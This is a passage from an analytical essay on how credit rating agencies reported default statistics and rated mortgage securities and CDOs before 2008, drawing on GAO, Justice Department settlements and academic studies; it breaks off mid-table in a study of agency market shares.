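The fuller histories had a different gap because they covered only ratings first issued since June 2007. GAO found no issuer ratings for Ford, General Electric or Allstate in one agency's file because the agency had rated all three since before that date. Another agency said that most newly rated companies, especially outside finance, were speculative grade, so its file would mainly describe riskier companies and not the older, safer ones.

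A common formula, such as the one the SEC later imposed, would have solved only part of this problem. GAO noted that agencies would still differ in what their grades measured, how they defined default and when they withdrew a rating. Some agencies also try to keep ratings steady through the business cycle, while at least one updates them more often as conditions change. Their transition rates would therefore differ even if each agency did its job well.

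### Honest differences and flattering ones

An agency could lower its reported default rate by defining default narrowly, keeping withdrawn ratings in the denominator, not tracking whether those ratings later default, and reporting only the cohort that performed best. GAO found that agencies differed on nearly all of these points, but it did not accuse any of them of choosing a method to look better. Readers cannot check for this using GAO's table, because it does not show which agency used which method.

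The available evidence mostly counts against the idea that agencies deliberately chose formulas to make their ratings look better. Of the eight agencies whose method for companies was clear, seven removed withdrawn ratings, which raises the default rate, and four of those seven used the crude version that raises it most. Moody's usually reports the adjusted rate, which was 42% for its 1996 cohort, but also publishes the unadjusted rate, which was 23%. S&P's treatment of distressed exchanges more than doubled its count of defaults in 2024. Reporting a single cohort in the 2009 filings also made an agency with a long record look worse, because 9.89% of speculative-grade companies in S&P's data defaulted that year, almost three times the long-run average.

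Other choices look more self-serving. One of the four agencies that GAO asked about withdrawn ratings did not track defaults after ratings were withdrawn, which lowers its reported default rate. The agency could have wanted to make its record look better, but it could equally have wanted to save money on tracking. Moody's and S&P both opposed standard measures in 2007, either because they had something to hide or because they sincerely thought their own methods were better.

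Good evidence of deliberate choice would be an internal comparison of two formulas, or a change of method after a bad year without a convincing explanation. GAO reported neither. Moody's changed its method when it moved to monthly cohorts, but it explained why, and the change does not obviously favour Moody's.

An agency could have removed much of the suspicion with little effort by publishing the number of ratings, defaults and withdrawals in each year of a cohort. Readers can use those counts to calculate the 4.0%, 4.3% and 5.0% rates in the invented example. They can calculate the 7.0% rate only if the agency also tracked the debts it no longer rated.

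## Why a good past record said little about new mortgage securities

Complete counts would have let readers check an agency's arithmetic, but would have told them little about risk in the top grades. AAA debts default so rarely that a record with no defaults is consistent with a wide range of true default rates. Mortgage securities also had a much shorter record than companies and were more likely to default together.

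### How much a clean record proves

If every debt has the same chance *p* of defaulting and defaults are independent, the chance of seeing no defaults among *n* debts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose an agency has rated 300 debts and none has defaulted. If the true rate were 1%, a record that clean would still turn up 4.9% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, then, 1% is about the highest rate the agency cannot rule out. The general rule for a record with no defaults is:

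95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the same rule, an AI system that makes no errors on 300 independent test cases could still have a true error rate of 1%.

Whether a bound of 1% is good enough depends on how far apart the grades are. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) lists the ten-year default rates that Fitch used in its model for rating CDOs: 0.19% for AAA, 0.89% for AA, 1.85% for A and 3.74% for BBB. With 300 AAA ratings, each followed for ten years without a default, an agency could show that its AAA debt was safer than A, but not that it was safer than AA. To support the 0.19% figure, it would need nearly 1,600 such ratings.

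### Defaults that come together

The rule of 3 ÷ *n* assumes that defaults are independent, and defaults on mortgage securities are not. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that house prices fall across the country. When they do, 20% of AAA mortgage securities default that year, and in all other years none do. The average default rate is again 1% a year. But an agency has a 95% chance of seeing no defaults in any given year, whether it rates 300 securities or 30,000, and a 60% chance of seeing none for ten years in a row. It would need 59 years without a default to have as much evidence against a 1% rate as 300 independent ratings without a default would provide.

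Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size:

Effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the default correlation, which is 0 if defaults are independent and 1 if all the securities default or survive together. In the example *ρ* is about 0.19, so one year's data on 300 securities measures the average default rate about as precisely as data on five independent securities would. Data on 30,000 securities would still be equivalent to data on about five independent ones.

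*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) gives the variance of defaults in a pool of mortgages, and the formula follows from it. Part of the variance comes from individual bad luck, such as a job loss, and shrinks as the pool grows. The rest comes from risks that all the borrowers share, so adding borrowers does not reduce it.

Pooling therefore made it harder to learn from the record. A company can default because of a fraud or a failed product even when the economy is doing well. In a large pool, such isolated defaults average out, so the senior tranche rarely defaults unless most of the borrowers get into trouble at once. Coval and colleagues compare these tranches to catastrophe bonds for the economy. An agency would need to observe them through several bad periods to learn how often they default, and it had not yet seen most mortgage securities go through even one.

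### A corporate scale with a short history

Moody's had data on corporate defaults going back to 1920, but its structured finance data began with securities issued in the early 1980s, and most of that market was far younger. According to Benmelech and Dlugosz, Moody's rated 2,825 structured finance tranches at the start of 1990 and 94,127 at the start of 2007. Arrangers first issued CDOs of asset-backed securities in 1999, and the early ones held a mixture that included aircraft leases and manufactured housing. These CDOs did not consist mainly of subprime mortgage securities and pieces of other CDOs until 2003, so nobody could have calculated a five-year default rate for that kind of CDO when the market collapsed in 2007.

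The loans were changing too. Coval and colleagues report that subprime lending grew from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. Over the same years, borrowers took on more debt relative to the value of their homes, and lenders asked for less proof of income. So even perfect measurements of loans from 1998 would have been a poor guide to loans from 2006.

Rising house prices also hid weak lending. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Preliminary Staff Report* (2010) on the mortgage crisis describes an unprecedented rise in home prices from 1998 to 2006, followed by a steep fall. While prices rise, a borrower who can't keep up with the payments can usually sell the house or refinance, and the lender gets its money back. The same borrower defaults once the house is worth less than the loan. Most of the data on subprime loans came from years when prices were rising.

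Despite these differences, the agencies graded mortgage securities on the scale they used for companies. Issuers wanted this because many investors could buy only debt above a certain grade. Coval and colleagues argue that using the same letters created an "illusion of comparability". About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. An investor who trusted AAA securities because of how AAA companies had performed was judging tens of thousands of new securities by the history of a few very strong companies.

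### What the agencies' figures showed, and what followed

The agencies' own figures from these years showed few defaults or downgrades. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 US Senate report, S&P put the cumulative default rate on home mortgage securities up to September 15, 2007 at 0.04% for those it had first rated AAA and 1.09% for those it had first rated BBB. Asset Securitization Report's *European Structured Finance Shows Continued Improvement, Moody’s Said* (2007) reported that Moody's had downgraded only eight tranches of European asset-backed and mortgage securities in 2006, or 0.3%, excluding CDOs.

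A cumulative default rate understates risk especially badly in a fast-growing market, because most of the securities it counts are too new to have defaulted. Suppose 1% of securities default, always exactly four years after issue, and the total number ever issued doubles every two years. Only a quarter of all securities issued are old enough to have defaulted, so the cumulative rate is 0.25%. An agency could report this figure honestly, and it would stay at a quarter of the true rate for as long as the market kept growing at that pace.

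Downgrades told a similar story. The table uses Benmelech and Dlugosz's counts of Moody's ratings.

| Year | Structured tranches downgraded | Average cut (notches) | Corporate bonds downgraded | Average cut (notches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 4.1% | 2.9 | 30.2% | 1.8 |
| 2003 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 16.9% | 1.6 |
| 2004 | 3.8% | 3.6 | 7.9% | 1.3 |
| 2005 | 1.4% | 2.5 | 8.6% | 1.5 |
| 2006 | 1.2% | 2.5 | 13.9% | 1.3 |
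| 2007 | 7.2% | 4.7 | 11.2% | 1.4 |

In 2006 a corporate bond was more than ten times as likely to be downgraded as a structured tranche. But when Moody's did downgrade a structured tranche, it usually made a larger cut, because the earlier rating had been further off. The size of these cuts suggested that structured ratings were less reliable than corporate ones, even though their low downgrade rate made them look more reliable.

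*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that Moody's and S&P began downgrading hundreds and then thousands of mortgage securities and CDOs in mid-2007. In the first nine months of 2008, Moody's made 36,880 downgrades of structured tranches, by an average of 5.6 notches, and 31% of them were of tranches rated AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz calculate that these downgrades affected 6.7% of rated tranches, but this is almost certainly too low, because they divide by 442,908 tranches and their whole database contains only 179,760. Even if every tranche in the database had still been outstanding, the share would have been 16%.

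The securities issued just before the crash did worst. The ABX indexes track the cost of insuring subprime mortgage securities, grouped by original grade and by half-year. An index near 100 means that investors expect almost no losses. These were the prices on September 25, 2008:

| Index vintage | Originally A | Originally BBB |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2006 | 22.42 | 9.44 |
| Second half of 2006 | 8.54 | 5.35 |
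| First half of 2007 | 7.42 | 5.33 |
| Second half of 2007 | 8.50 | 5.85 |

These are market prices, not default rates, and forced sales probably pushed them below what the securities would eventually pay. But investors clearly expected to lose most of their money on securities that had looked safe in S&P's figures a year earlier. They also saw little difference between A and BBB in the later vintages, so the ratings had lost much of their discrimination as well as their calibration.

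CDOs built from such securities lost higher ratings, including AAA. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of its AAA tranches in CDOs of asset-backed securities. Of 30 such tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 went from AAA to speculative grade, according to Coval and colleagues. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reports that Maxim, a CDO manager, had told a conference that managers who stayed in the business were "doing it right". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs defaulted on interest payments, including payments on bonds first rated AAA, and the agencies cut everything in the other six to speculative grade.

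### Why small errors became large ones

Some of these ratings may have been deliberately lenient, but honest mistakes could have done much of the damage, because tranching magnifies them. Coval and colleagues begin with two bonds, each with a probability *p* of defaulting, and a senior tranche that fails only if both do. Its chance of default is:

*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and no correlation, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of default. If *ρ* is really 0.2, the chance is 2.8%, and if the bonds always default together, it is 10%. Errors in *p* also have a magnified effect. If *p* is really 20%, still with no correlation, the senior tranche's risk is 4% instead of 1%. With three independent bonds and a tranche that fails only if all three default, the same error raises the risk eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%.

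Coval and colleagues then simulated something closer to a real CDO. Each pool held 100 bonds with a 5% chance of default over five years, a 50% recovery after default and a default correlation of 0.20. The bottom tranche took the first 6% of losses, the middle tranche took losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche took the rest. They also pooled the middle tranches of 40 such CDOs and divided that pool at the same points, creating a CDO-squared. They graded every tranche by comparing its simulated default risk with Fitch's historical rates. The table shows how the grades, without plus and minus signs, change when one assumption is wrong.

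| Tranche | As assumed | Default chance 7.5% | Default chance 10% | Correlation 0.40 | Correlation 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, middle | BBB | B | CCC | BB | B |
| CDO, senior | AAA | AAA | A | A | BBB |
| CDO-squared, middle | AAA | BBB | Below the scale | B | C |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

Raising the chance of default from 5% to 7.5% would lower the underlying bonds' rating by only two notches, within the BB range, but would lower the middle tranche of the CDO-squared from AAA to BBB. At 10%, that tranche would lose half its expected payoff.

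This happens because the layers are thin. At a 10% default chance, the middle tranches of the original CDOs lose about 8% of their expected payoff, which is tolerable for someone who holds one of them. But the middle layer of the CDO-squared starts taking losses when the tranches beneath it lose 6%, and it is worthless when they lose 12%, so an average loss of 8% is enough to reach it. Under the original assumptions, the average loss was below 1%, so the layer looked almost completely safe.

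The ordinary senior tranche holds up much better. At a 10% chance of default, its rating drops to A, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01%. So tranching was not hopeless in itself, but mortgage securities were already tranches, and a CDO that bought their middle layers was in effect a CDO-squared.

Coval and colleagues chose their numbers to resemble the market broadly, not to match any particular deal. They assumed that defaults were correlated within each of the 40 pools but independent between pools. This probably makes the repackaged securities look safer than the real ones were, because real mortgage pools depended on the same housing market. If the simulated pools had too, the middle tranche of the CDO-squared might not have earned a AAA rating.

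Real CDOs were concentrated. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 533 CDOs of asset-backed securities issued between 2005 and 2007. Although the average one held 150 securities, about 70% of its assets were home mortgage or home equity securities, and another 19% were pieces of other CDOs that depended on housing. About three-quarters of its assets dated from 2005 and 2006. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explains that the models relied on successful loans in some regions to offset losses in others. That offset disappeared when house prices fell across the country.

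### Was the fall in house prices outside experience?

The agencies' main defence is that the fall in house prices had no precedent in their historical data. This is partly right. They had no modern example of a long national fall, so they could not have measured how subprime loans would perform in one, and no formula for the default rate would have supplied the missing data.

However, a mild but prolonged fall in house prices may have been enough to make the models fail, even without an unprecedented crash. Coval and colleagues quote one critical investor's recollection of a call with Fitch in March 2007. According to Robert Rodriguez, head of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, Fitch's staff said their model assumed that prices would keep rising by a low or middling single-digit percentage each year, as they had for the past 50 years. When asked about a long decline of 1% to 2% a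 year, they said the model would "break down completely", and that a 2% decline might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

Fifty years of rising prices were also much weaker evidence than they seemed. If the years are treated as independent, the rule of 3 ÷ *n* means that 50 years without a fall are compatible with a chance of a fall of up to 6% a year, or 27% over five years. Fitch's historical default rate for AAA companies was about 0.02% a year. If a security fails whenever house prices fall, its agency would need about 15,000 years of rising prices to justify AAA from the record alone. An agency could still reasonably have awarded AAA if the senior tranche had enough protection to survive a large fall, but not by assuming that prices wouldn't fall.

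The agencies also had warnings, some of them their own. In 2002 and 2003 Moody's downgraded many CDOs of high-yield corporate bonds, which had been popular in the boom and did badly in the recession that followed. Benmelech and Dlugosz see this as the start of a pattern in which a type of deal spreads in good times and lasts only until the economy weakens. They also quote a 2003 warning by Donald van Deventer and Kenji Imai that common models ignored how economy-wide shocks affect each borrower's risk of default. In 2005 Moody's wrote that CDO pools were becoming concentrated in home mortgage securities and that this made many simultaneous defaults more likely. It changed its model in response, but CDOs rated with the new method still performed very badly.

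According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the head of Moody's told Congress that the agency had been publishing warnings about mortgage risks since July 2003. S&P published a report in September 2005 called "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?" These warnings are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could have seen the danger, but they are compatible with the narrower defence that the agencies expected some decline and badly misjudged its size and effects.

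Even that defence does not justify so many AAA ratings, because not knowing a default rate is itself a reason for a lower grade. In the example of the three independent bonds, suppose the agency thinks the default chance is equally likely to be 5% for all three or 15% for all three. The average is still 10%, but the chance that all three default is 0.175%, compared with 0.1% if the rate were known to be 10%, because the bad case adds more risk than the good case removes. Coval and colleagues recommend building this uncertainty into ratings and accept that far fewer securities would then qualify for AAA.

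### The longer record

S&P Global's five-year default rate over 1976–2024 was 3.49% for AAA structured securities and 0.34% for AAA companies. The structured securities' rate works out at about 0.7% a year, which is close to the rate for companies in the lowest investment grade, one notch above speculative, in the Fitch table that Coval and colleagues use. The comparison is rough because Fitch and S&P may count defaults differently.

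Investors in AAA companies have also had more time to react. In S&P Global's yearly figures from 1981 to 2024, no company rated AAA at the start of a year defaulted during that year. The few that defaulted within five years had all lost their AAA rating first.

For structured finance, S&P counts only one originally AAA security from each deal. This is sensible because the AAA tranches of a single deal tend to fail together, so counting them all would treat one failure as several. But different deals also depend on the same housing market, and S&P's 49 years of data contain only one national collapse in house prices. The 3.49% figure is therefore much less certain than the number of securities behind it suggests, and it could be too high or too low for the AAA securities on sale today.

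## How ratings departed from the agencies' published standards before 2008

Moody's and S&P did not always follow their own rules, though short histories and shared risks could have misled them even if they had. Much of the evidence for these departures comes from internal emails, memos and minutes that the US Justice Department obtained while investigating the two agencies' ratings of mortgage securities and CDOs. It concerns how they assigned ratings, not how they later counted defaults. Even an accurate default table can fail to show that standards have loosened until the debts with inflated ratings start to default.

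### Agreed facts and allegations

In February 2015 S&P and its parent company agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P also acknowledged a written statement of facts under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2015). Moody's acknowledged a similar statement in January 2017, when it agreed to pay $864 million to the department, 21 states and the District. These statements are strong evidence, because neither agency had much reason to accept damaging claims that it could disprove.

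No court decided either case, however. According to Fortune's *Moody's Pays $864 Million to U.S., States Over Pre-Crisis Ratings* (2017), S&P settled after the government filed a $5 billion fraud suit, and Moody's settled before the government sued. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with Moody's (2017) records only a belief that the government had "potential legal claims". S&P's parent, McGraw Hill Financial (2015), said its settlement contained "no findings of violations of law". Moody's (2017) said the same of its settlement, added that it had not admitted liability, and stood behind the integrity of its ratings. Both companies described the terms accurately, but the lack of findings doesn't clear them of wrongdoing.

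Some officials claimed more than the agencies had acknowledged. When the Justice Department announced the S&P settlement, a department official said that S&P had admitted facts that made clear "its own unlawful role" in the crisis. S&P had not agreed to that conclusion, or to the charge that it had run a scheme to defraud investors. Connecticut alleged that Moody's had knowingly inflated its ratings, which Moody's did not acknowledge.

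Before it settled, S&P tried to have the federal suit dismissed. It argued that its claims to be independent and objective were "puffery", meaning sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge OKs feds' $5B suit against Standard & Poor's* reports that Judge David Carter called this defence "deeply and unavoidably troubling" and let the case proceed, without ruling on its merits. S&P also argued that the issuing banks had the same information and models as its analysts, so faulty ratings could not have fooled them. Carter responded by asking whether S&P was asserting that its ratings had added "absolutely zero material value" (Carrier Management, 2013).

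### Moody's mortgage tool

Moody's told investors that its structured finance ratings measured expected loss, not just the chance of default. Under the method it published for mortgage securities in 1996, analysts calculated expected loss for each tranche. *Annex 1*, the agreed statement of facts in the Justice Department's settlement with Moody's, describes a different practice from 2001 onwards.

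A Moody's rating committee estimated the expected loss on the whole pool and the credit enhancement needed for an Aaa rating. Credit enhancement is the amount a pool can lose before a given tranche loses anything. An internal tool then calculated the enhancement needed for each lower grade using what Moody's called a "simple arithmetic algorithm". Moody's had designed the tool to reproduce the ratings of an older model that calculated expected losses, but the tool did not calculate them for any tranche below Aaa.

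This matters because two tranches with the same protection can have very different expected losses. Suppose a thin tranche and a thick tranche both start to lose money once their pool has lost 10%. The thin one absorbs the next 1% of losses and the thick one absorbs the next 10%. If the pool has a 5% chance of losing 12% and otherwise loses less than 10%, both tranches have a 5% chance of default. But the thin one would lose everything and the thick one only a fifth, so their expected losses are 5% and 1%. Moody's had special rules that required more protection for thin tranches, but those did not involve calculating an expected loss either.

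The tool also set the protection needed for a B2 rating, a speculative grade, equal to the pool's expected loss. A tranche with only that much protection loses money whenever the pool does worse than expected. The mortgage group knew the two were not equal. An internal memo of January 2007 called treating them as interchangeable "NOT correct" and advised staff to avoid the comparison because the topic was "pretty sensitive". Equating them affected the protection required for every grade below Aaa.

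In September 2006 Moody's publicly presented a new subprime model and said it included a tool "that matches expected losses to Moody's guidelines". A month later, senior managers decided to examine the tool more closely. Their stated goal was to confirm an expected-loss method while changing the protection levels as little as possible. In October 2007 a senior manager called the mortgage ratings "the biggest issue TODAY" and wrote that a colleague's first pass showed they were "4 notches off".

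Four notches separate A2, in the middle of the A range, from Baa3, the lowest investment grade. The manager was reporting a preliminary result and did not give the direction of the error, though the B2 assumption would have made ratings too high. The tool seems to have been a shortcut that nobody checked for years. Nothing in the agreed facts indicates that Moody's introduced it to win business, but by 2006 the company was describing it inaccurately to the public.

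### A more lenient Aaa

For CDOs, Moody's did calculate expected losses, and it compared them with the limits in its published table of idealized losses. In March 2004 an internal memo warned that Moody's might be unable to compete for synthetic CDOs, which take on credit risk through derivatives instead of buying debt, "with current Aaa standard". Four weeks later a committee let analysts replace the Aaa limit with the geometric mean of the limits for Aaa and the next grade down, Aa1:

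More lenient limit = √(Aaa limit × Aa1 limit)

With invented limits of 0.01% for Aaa and 0.10% for Aa1, the new limit would be 0.032%, more than three times the old one. An ordinary average of the two would be even more lenient, at 0.055%.

| Date | Decision | What Moody's told the general market |
|---|---|---|
| April 2004 | Geometric mean allowed for synthetic CDOs with fixed pools | Nothing |
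| By 2005 | Extended to CDOs that buy debt | Nothing, though many arrangers and issuers knew |
| May 2006 | Every structured finance group may use the published limit, the geometric mean or the ordinary average | Nothing |
| November 2008 | CDO group returns to the published limit | Nothing |
| 2010 | Geometric mean removed from the public rating software | Results now about half a notch stricter at Aaa, with no mention of the geometric mean |

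The committee's argument for the change, according to its minutes, was that the Aaa limit was far stricter, relative to companies' default history, than the limit for any other grade. Relaxing it might therefore have made the scale more consistent. But Moody's could have done that openly by revising the table. An internal team proposed a revision in 2005, which the committee accepted conditionally and then rejected. In 2006 the committee widened the exception anyway. According to the April 2004 minutes, the strict limit was also "a serious business issue for synthetics", and Moody's would make no formal announcement.

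From June 2005, Moody's code of conduct committed it to publicly disclosing any material change to its rating methods. The vote of May 2006 is hard to reconcile with that commitment, unless a difference of about half a notch is too small to be material. A Justice Department official said that investors "naturally expected Moody's to follow its own published methods". That expectation was reasonable, since the point of publishing a limit is to let others rely on it.

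Half a notch is small beside the average cut of 5.6 notches that Moody's made to downgraded structured tranches in 2008, so the lenient limit can't explain much of the collapse by itself. But it also affected other ratings. Until the spring of 2007, Moody's rated CDO-squareds as if the Aaa tranches they held from other CDOs met the published limit. That May it began adding a stress to its models to allow for the weaker standard, which most investors still didn't know about.

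Nobody could have detected this change from a default table. Even if investors lost everything in every default, an agency would need about 9,500 independent tranches with no defaults to rule out a rate of 0.032%. Similar leniency would be easier to detect in outputs that an AI system gives 99% confidence, because a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% would be apparent within a few hundred checked cases.

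Moody's CDO method also made high grades easier to get because it discounted future losses to their present value but did not discount the loss limits in its table. At an interest rate of 5%, a $100 loss in ten years counted as $61, and higher rates shrank it further, which made it easier for a CDO to pass. One analyst called the mismatch "wrong", and another estimated that it raised ratings by at most one notch over ten years. The revised table that the committee rejected would have fixed the mismatch.

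Moody's also adopted new assumptions about how closely defaults were correlated. The new framework was supposed to deal better with CDOs concentrated in mortgages. When Moody's tested it on four CDOs, the two that held mortgage securities looked safer because their expected losses fell. Expected losses stayed about the same for a mixed CDO and rose for a CDO-squared. In February 2005 CDO managers noted that the change had apparently "made us more competitive". These mixed results do not show that Moody's rigged the assumptions.

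### S&P's model update

S&P's code of conduct said that an issuer's fee "must not be a factor" in its analysis. The Justice Department's *Annex 1* to the S&P settlement describes how business goals influenced an update of CDO Evaluator, the model S&P used to rate collateralized debt obligations (CDOs).

In 2004 the head of S&P's global CDO group set targets for the new version's results. He wanted it to have little effect on one profitable type of CDO and to improve results on investment-grade deals by two to three notches, so that S&P could gain market share in synthetic CDOs. By his account, he and a colleague resisted a senior analyst's proposed changes because they expected S&P to lose business over them. He also told staff to start testing a "default matrix" of his own with customers, and later described that decision as partly a business one. S&P never adopted the matrix, so it is evidence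 of his motives but doesn't show that any rating was inflated.

S&P planned to release the finished model in July 2005 and sent details to investment banks in advance. One bank replied that the existing model gave the "best" ratings of the three large agencies on certain pools of lower-rated debt, and that S&P would lose this advantage. Within two days, the new head of the CDO group reported that the release had been "toned down and slowed down". Consulting customers about a new model is reasonable, since they may spot real mistakes, but S&P delayed this one because a bank complained about losing generous ratings.

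### Late downgrades and a stable record

S&P's handling of existing mortgage ratings is more troubling. On November 14, 2006, the head of the group that monitored them sent colleagues a spreadsheet called "Subprime_Trouble.XLS". In more than half of the subprime deals S&P had rated that year, seriously overdue loans already equalled at least a quarter of the protection beneath the lowest-rated tranche.

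On February 7, 2007, her group recommended a public warning of possible downgrades for tranches from about 30 deals, and closer internal monitoring for tranches from about 20 more. Five days later, a committee, which included staff who rated new deals, issued warnings on only 18 tranches from 11 deals. By June, S&P's analysts had rerun all 18,000 subprime ratings issued since 1996. For tranches rated BBB or lower, seriously overdue loans in the pools exceeded the protection against losses, on average. S&P put 612 tranches on public watch on July 10 and announced large-scale downgrades two days later.

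The evidence about why S&P waited is mixed. Right after the February decision, the head of the monitoring group wrote that she was "fine with where we are". But several colleagues said she regularly complained that executives would not let her downgrade subprime securities as she wanted because they feared for S&P's business. Another manager said he was told at the time that the head of structured finance had decided on only "incremental downgrades". S&P acknowledged these accounts in the agreed facts, though they remain people's recollections.

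There was also a legitimate reason for caution, because some borrowers with overdue loans catch up. But that can't excuse how S&P rated CDOs. From February 7 to July 10, it kept issuing and confirming ratings on CDOs that depended heavily on subprime securities without adjusting for the downgrades it expected, though it could have done so without first announcing them.

Late downgrades also distort the published record. Suppose 1,000 securities start the year at BBB, and by autumn 200 are as risky as B debt. If the agency downgrades those 200 at once, its transition matrix shows 80% of BBB ratings unchanged. If it waits until January, the matrix shows 100% unchanged, and the next BBB cohort starts with 200 securities that are already misrated. A high share of unchanged ratings can therefore mean either that the original ratings were good or that the agency was slow to correct them.

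The delay from February to July 2007 would not have changed S&P's annual matrix, because both months fall in the same year. But if S&P had acted on the November spreadsheet before the end of 2006, the first downgrades would have appeared in that year's figures, the latest annual figures available to investors buying the last CDOs of the boom.

Delaying downgrades will make an agency's transition matrix look better at first but its one-year default rates look worse later, because a security that should have been downgraded still counts against its old rating, such as BBB, when it defaults. A mortgage security can take years to default after its loans go bad, so investors see the better-looking transition matrix first. The delayed downgrades then come all at once. Benmelech and Dlugosz count more than 2,000 structured finance downgrades in November 2007 alone, with 500 tranches cut by more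 than ten notches, enough to take a AAA security to BB or lower.

### CDO ratings above the model's output

The settlements are based on particular decisions and emails, so they don't show how far ratings departed from the models across the market. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) measured the gap for 916 CDOs dating from January 1997 to December 2007, all rated by one large agency that their later work identifies as S&P.

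S&P's model estimated the share of a CDO's pool that could default in a scenario so severe that a worse one should be only as likely as a default on a AAA bond. If that share was 30%, the model supported a AAA rating for at most 70% of the CDO. In a 2009 working paper, Griffin and Tang compared this limit with the share of each CDO that S&P rated AAA. The limit averaged about 63%, while the share rated AAA averaged 75.5%. The AAA share exceeded the limit in 84% of the CDOs.

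S&P added the most AAA to the CDOs that did worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model allowed an average of 42.6% of a CDO to be rated AAA, and S&P added 26.8 percentage points, for a total of 69.4%. In the top fifth, S&P added almost nothing, and 85.3% was rated AAA.

Some of this could be innocent, but two findings count against that explanation. Analysts who saw that the model was too harsh on some CDOs would naturally add most where it allowed least. The agencies said openly that a committee might depart from the model because of, for example, the manager's experience or insurance on the deal, but Griffin and Tang found that neither factor explained the additions. CDOs with larger additions also suffered worse downgrades later, which should not have happened if analysts had been correcting for real strengths that the model missed.

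Griffin and Tang also found that the model's limit was too generous. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only S&P's default standard for AA. This increased the AAA-rated share of a CDO by another 2.7 percentage points on average. Around April 1, 2007, most new CDOs began to meet the stated AAA standard exactly, which suggests that S&P had changed its practice, not just corrected scattered errors.

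With both departures removed, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating, which is eight notches lower, compared with the half notch from Moody's lenient Aaa limit. The working paper put the difference in value at $86 billion across the 916 CDOs. Mass downgrades of CDOs began in August 2007, and by the end of July 2009 only 36.9% of the original AAA ratings in the sample were intact.

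### Shopping and catering

An issuer can get an inflated rating even if no agency lowers its standards. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp model an issuer that collects several ratings and publishes only the most favourable. The published rating is therefore too high, even though each agency's rating is right on average.

The size of the bias depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one notch, the better of two ratings will be 0.56 notches too high on average, and the best of three 0.85. If the standard deviation is only a fifth of a notch, as it might be for a simple bond, the bias falls to 0.11 and 0.17. More competition increases the bias, because the issuer has more ratings to choose from. Skreta and Veldkamp use the role of disagreement to explain why ratings inflation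 appeared so late, even though issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. In their account, shopping had little effect until securities became complex enough for agencies to disagree about them.

In a different model, by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, the agencies themselves inflate ratings to attract business. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) calls this behaviour catering. In the Bolton model, competition encourages inflation, which may ease in a bust, when agencies worry more about their reputations. A former Moody's manager told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission about a case that fits either account. When he refused to rate a questionable CDO, the banker brought in another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

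The two explanations predict different results. If agencies stick to their standards and issuers only shop for ratings, a CDO with two AAA ratings should be safer than one that could get only one. Investors seem to have believed this, since they accepted yields about 0.05 percentage points lower on CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P. But among 2,790 CDOs, the odds of a formal event of default, such as a missed interest payment, were about 0.3 to 0.4 times as high for CDOs with one of these ratings as for CDOs with both. Only 11.1% of the CDOs had a single rating, so this comparison is less reliable than the sample size suggests. Benmelech and Dlugosz had found that, among the securities inside CDOs, those with one rating did worse, though their data ended in January 2008.

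More direct evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions. Moody's and S&P differed by an average of 57.2% on default correlations for the same CDO and by 30.3% on default probabilities, yet they usually gave AAA to the same tranches. When Moody's model allowed ten percentage points more AAA than S&P's, S&P raised the AAA share about seven points above its own model's result, while Moody's added about 3.5 points when S&P's assumptions allowed ten more. The agencies did not discuss deals with each other, but a banker could tell one agency how much AAA the other was prepared to allow.

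At both S&P and Moody's, larger additions predicted larger downgrades later, and the agency that had originally thought a CDO riskier tended to downgrade it further. This is good evidence that the agencies were catering to issuers, rather than moving towards each other's ratings for good reasons outside their models. Issuers could pressure the agencies, though, only because they were free to shop for ratings. Publishing every rating that an issuer asked for would let investors see the ones it rejected, but it would not expose catering, because both agencies would have published AAA.

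## Why the published figures changed so little behaviour

An agency can keep inflating its ratings only while it loses no business by doing so. The SEC meant disclosure to make such losses more likely, expecting published default and transition rates to hurt the reputations of agencies that compromised their standards and help small agencies with good records break into the market. Neither could happen unless issuers and investors looked at the figures and acted on them.

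### Did better records win more business?

Bai tested this on seven agencies from 2000 to 2009: Moody's, S&P, Fitch, the Canadian agency DBRS, the insurance specialist A.M. Best, and two Japanese agencies, JCR and R&I. For each year, she compared an agency's earlier performance with its share of the new long-term ratings that industrial companies, financial institutions and insurers paid for. The performance data came from Bloomberg, which issuers could consult through their financial advisers. Most of the study therefore covers years when the data was available but no law required its disclosure.

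Bai measured performance in four ways, over the previous year and again over the previous three years. The default ratio is the number of defaults divided by the number of ratings. The "fallen angels" ratio is the share of investment-grade ratings that dropped to speculative grade or default. The other two count all rating changes, and changes of three notches or more, relative to the number of ratings. She treated a low figure as a good record on all four. For industrial companies, she found:

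| Agency | Share of new ratings | Average one-year default ratio |
|---|---|---|
| S&P | 42.7% | 5% |
| Moody's | 31.1% | 6% |
| Fitch | 16.9% | 1% |
| JCR | 3.5% | 1% |
| R&I | 3.0% | 0% |
| DBRS | 2.8% | 2% |

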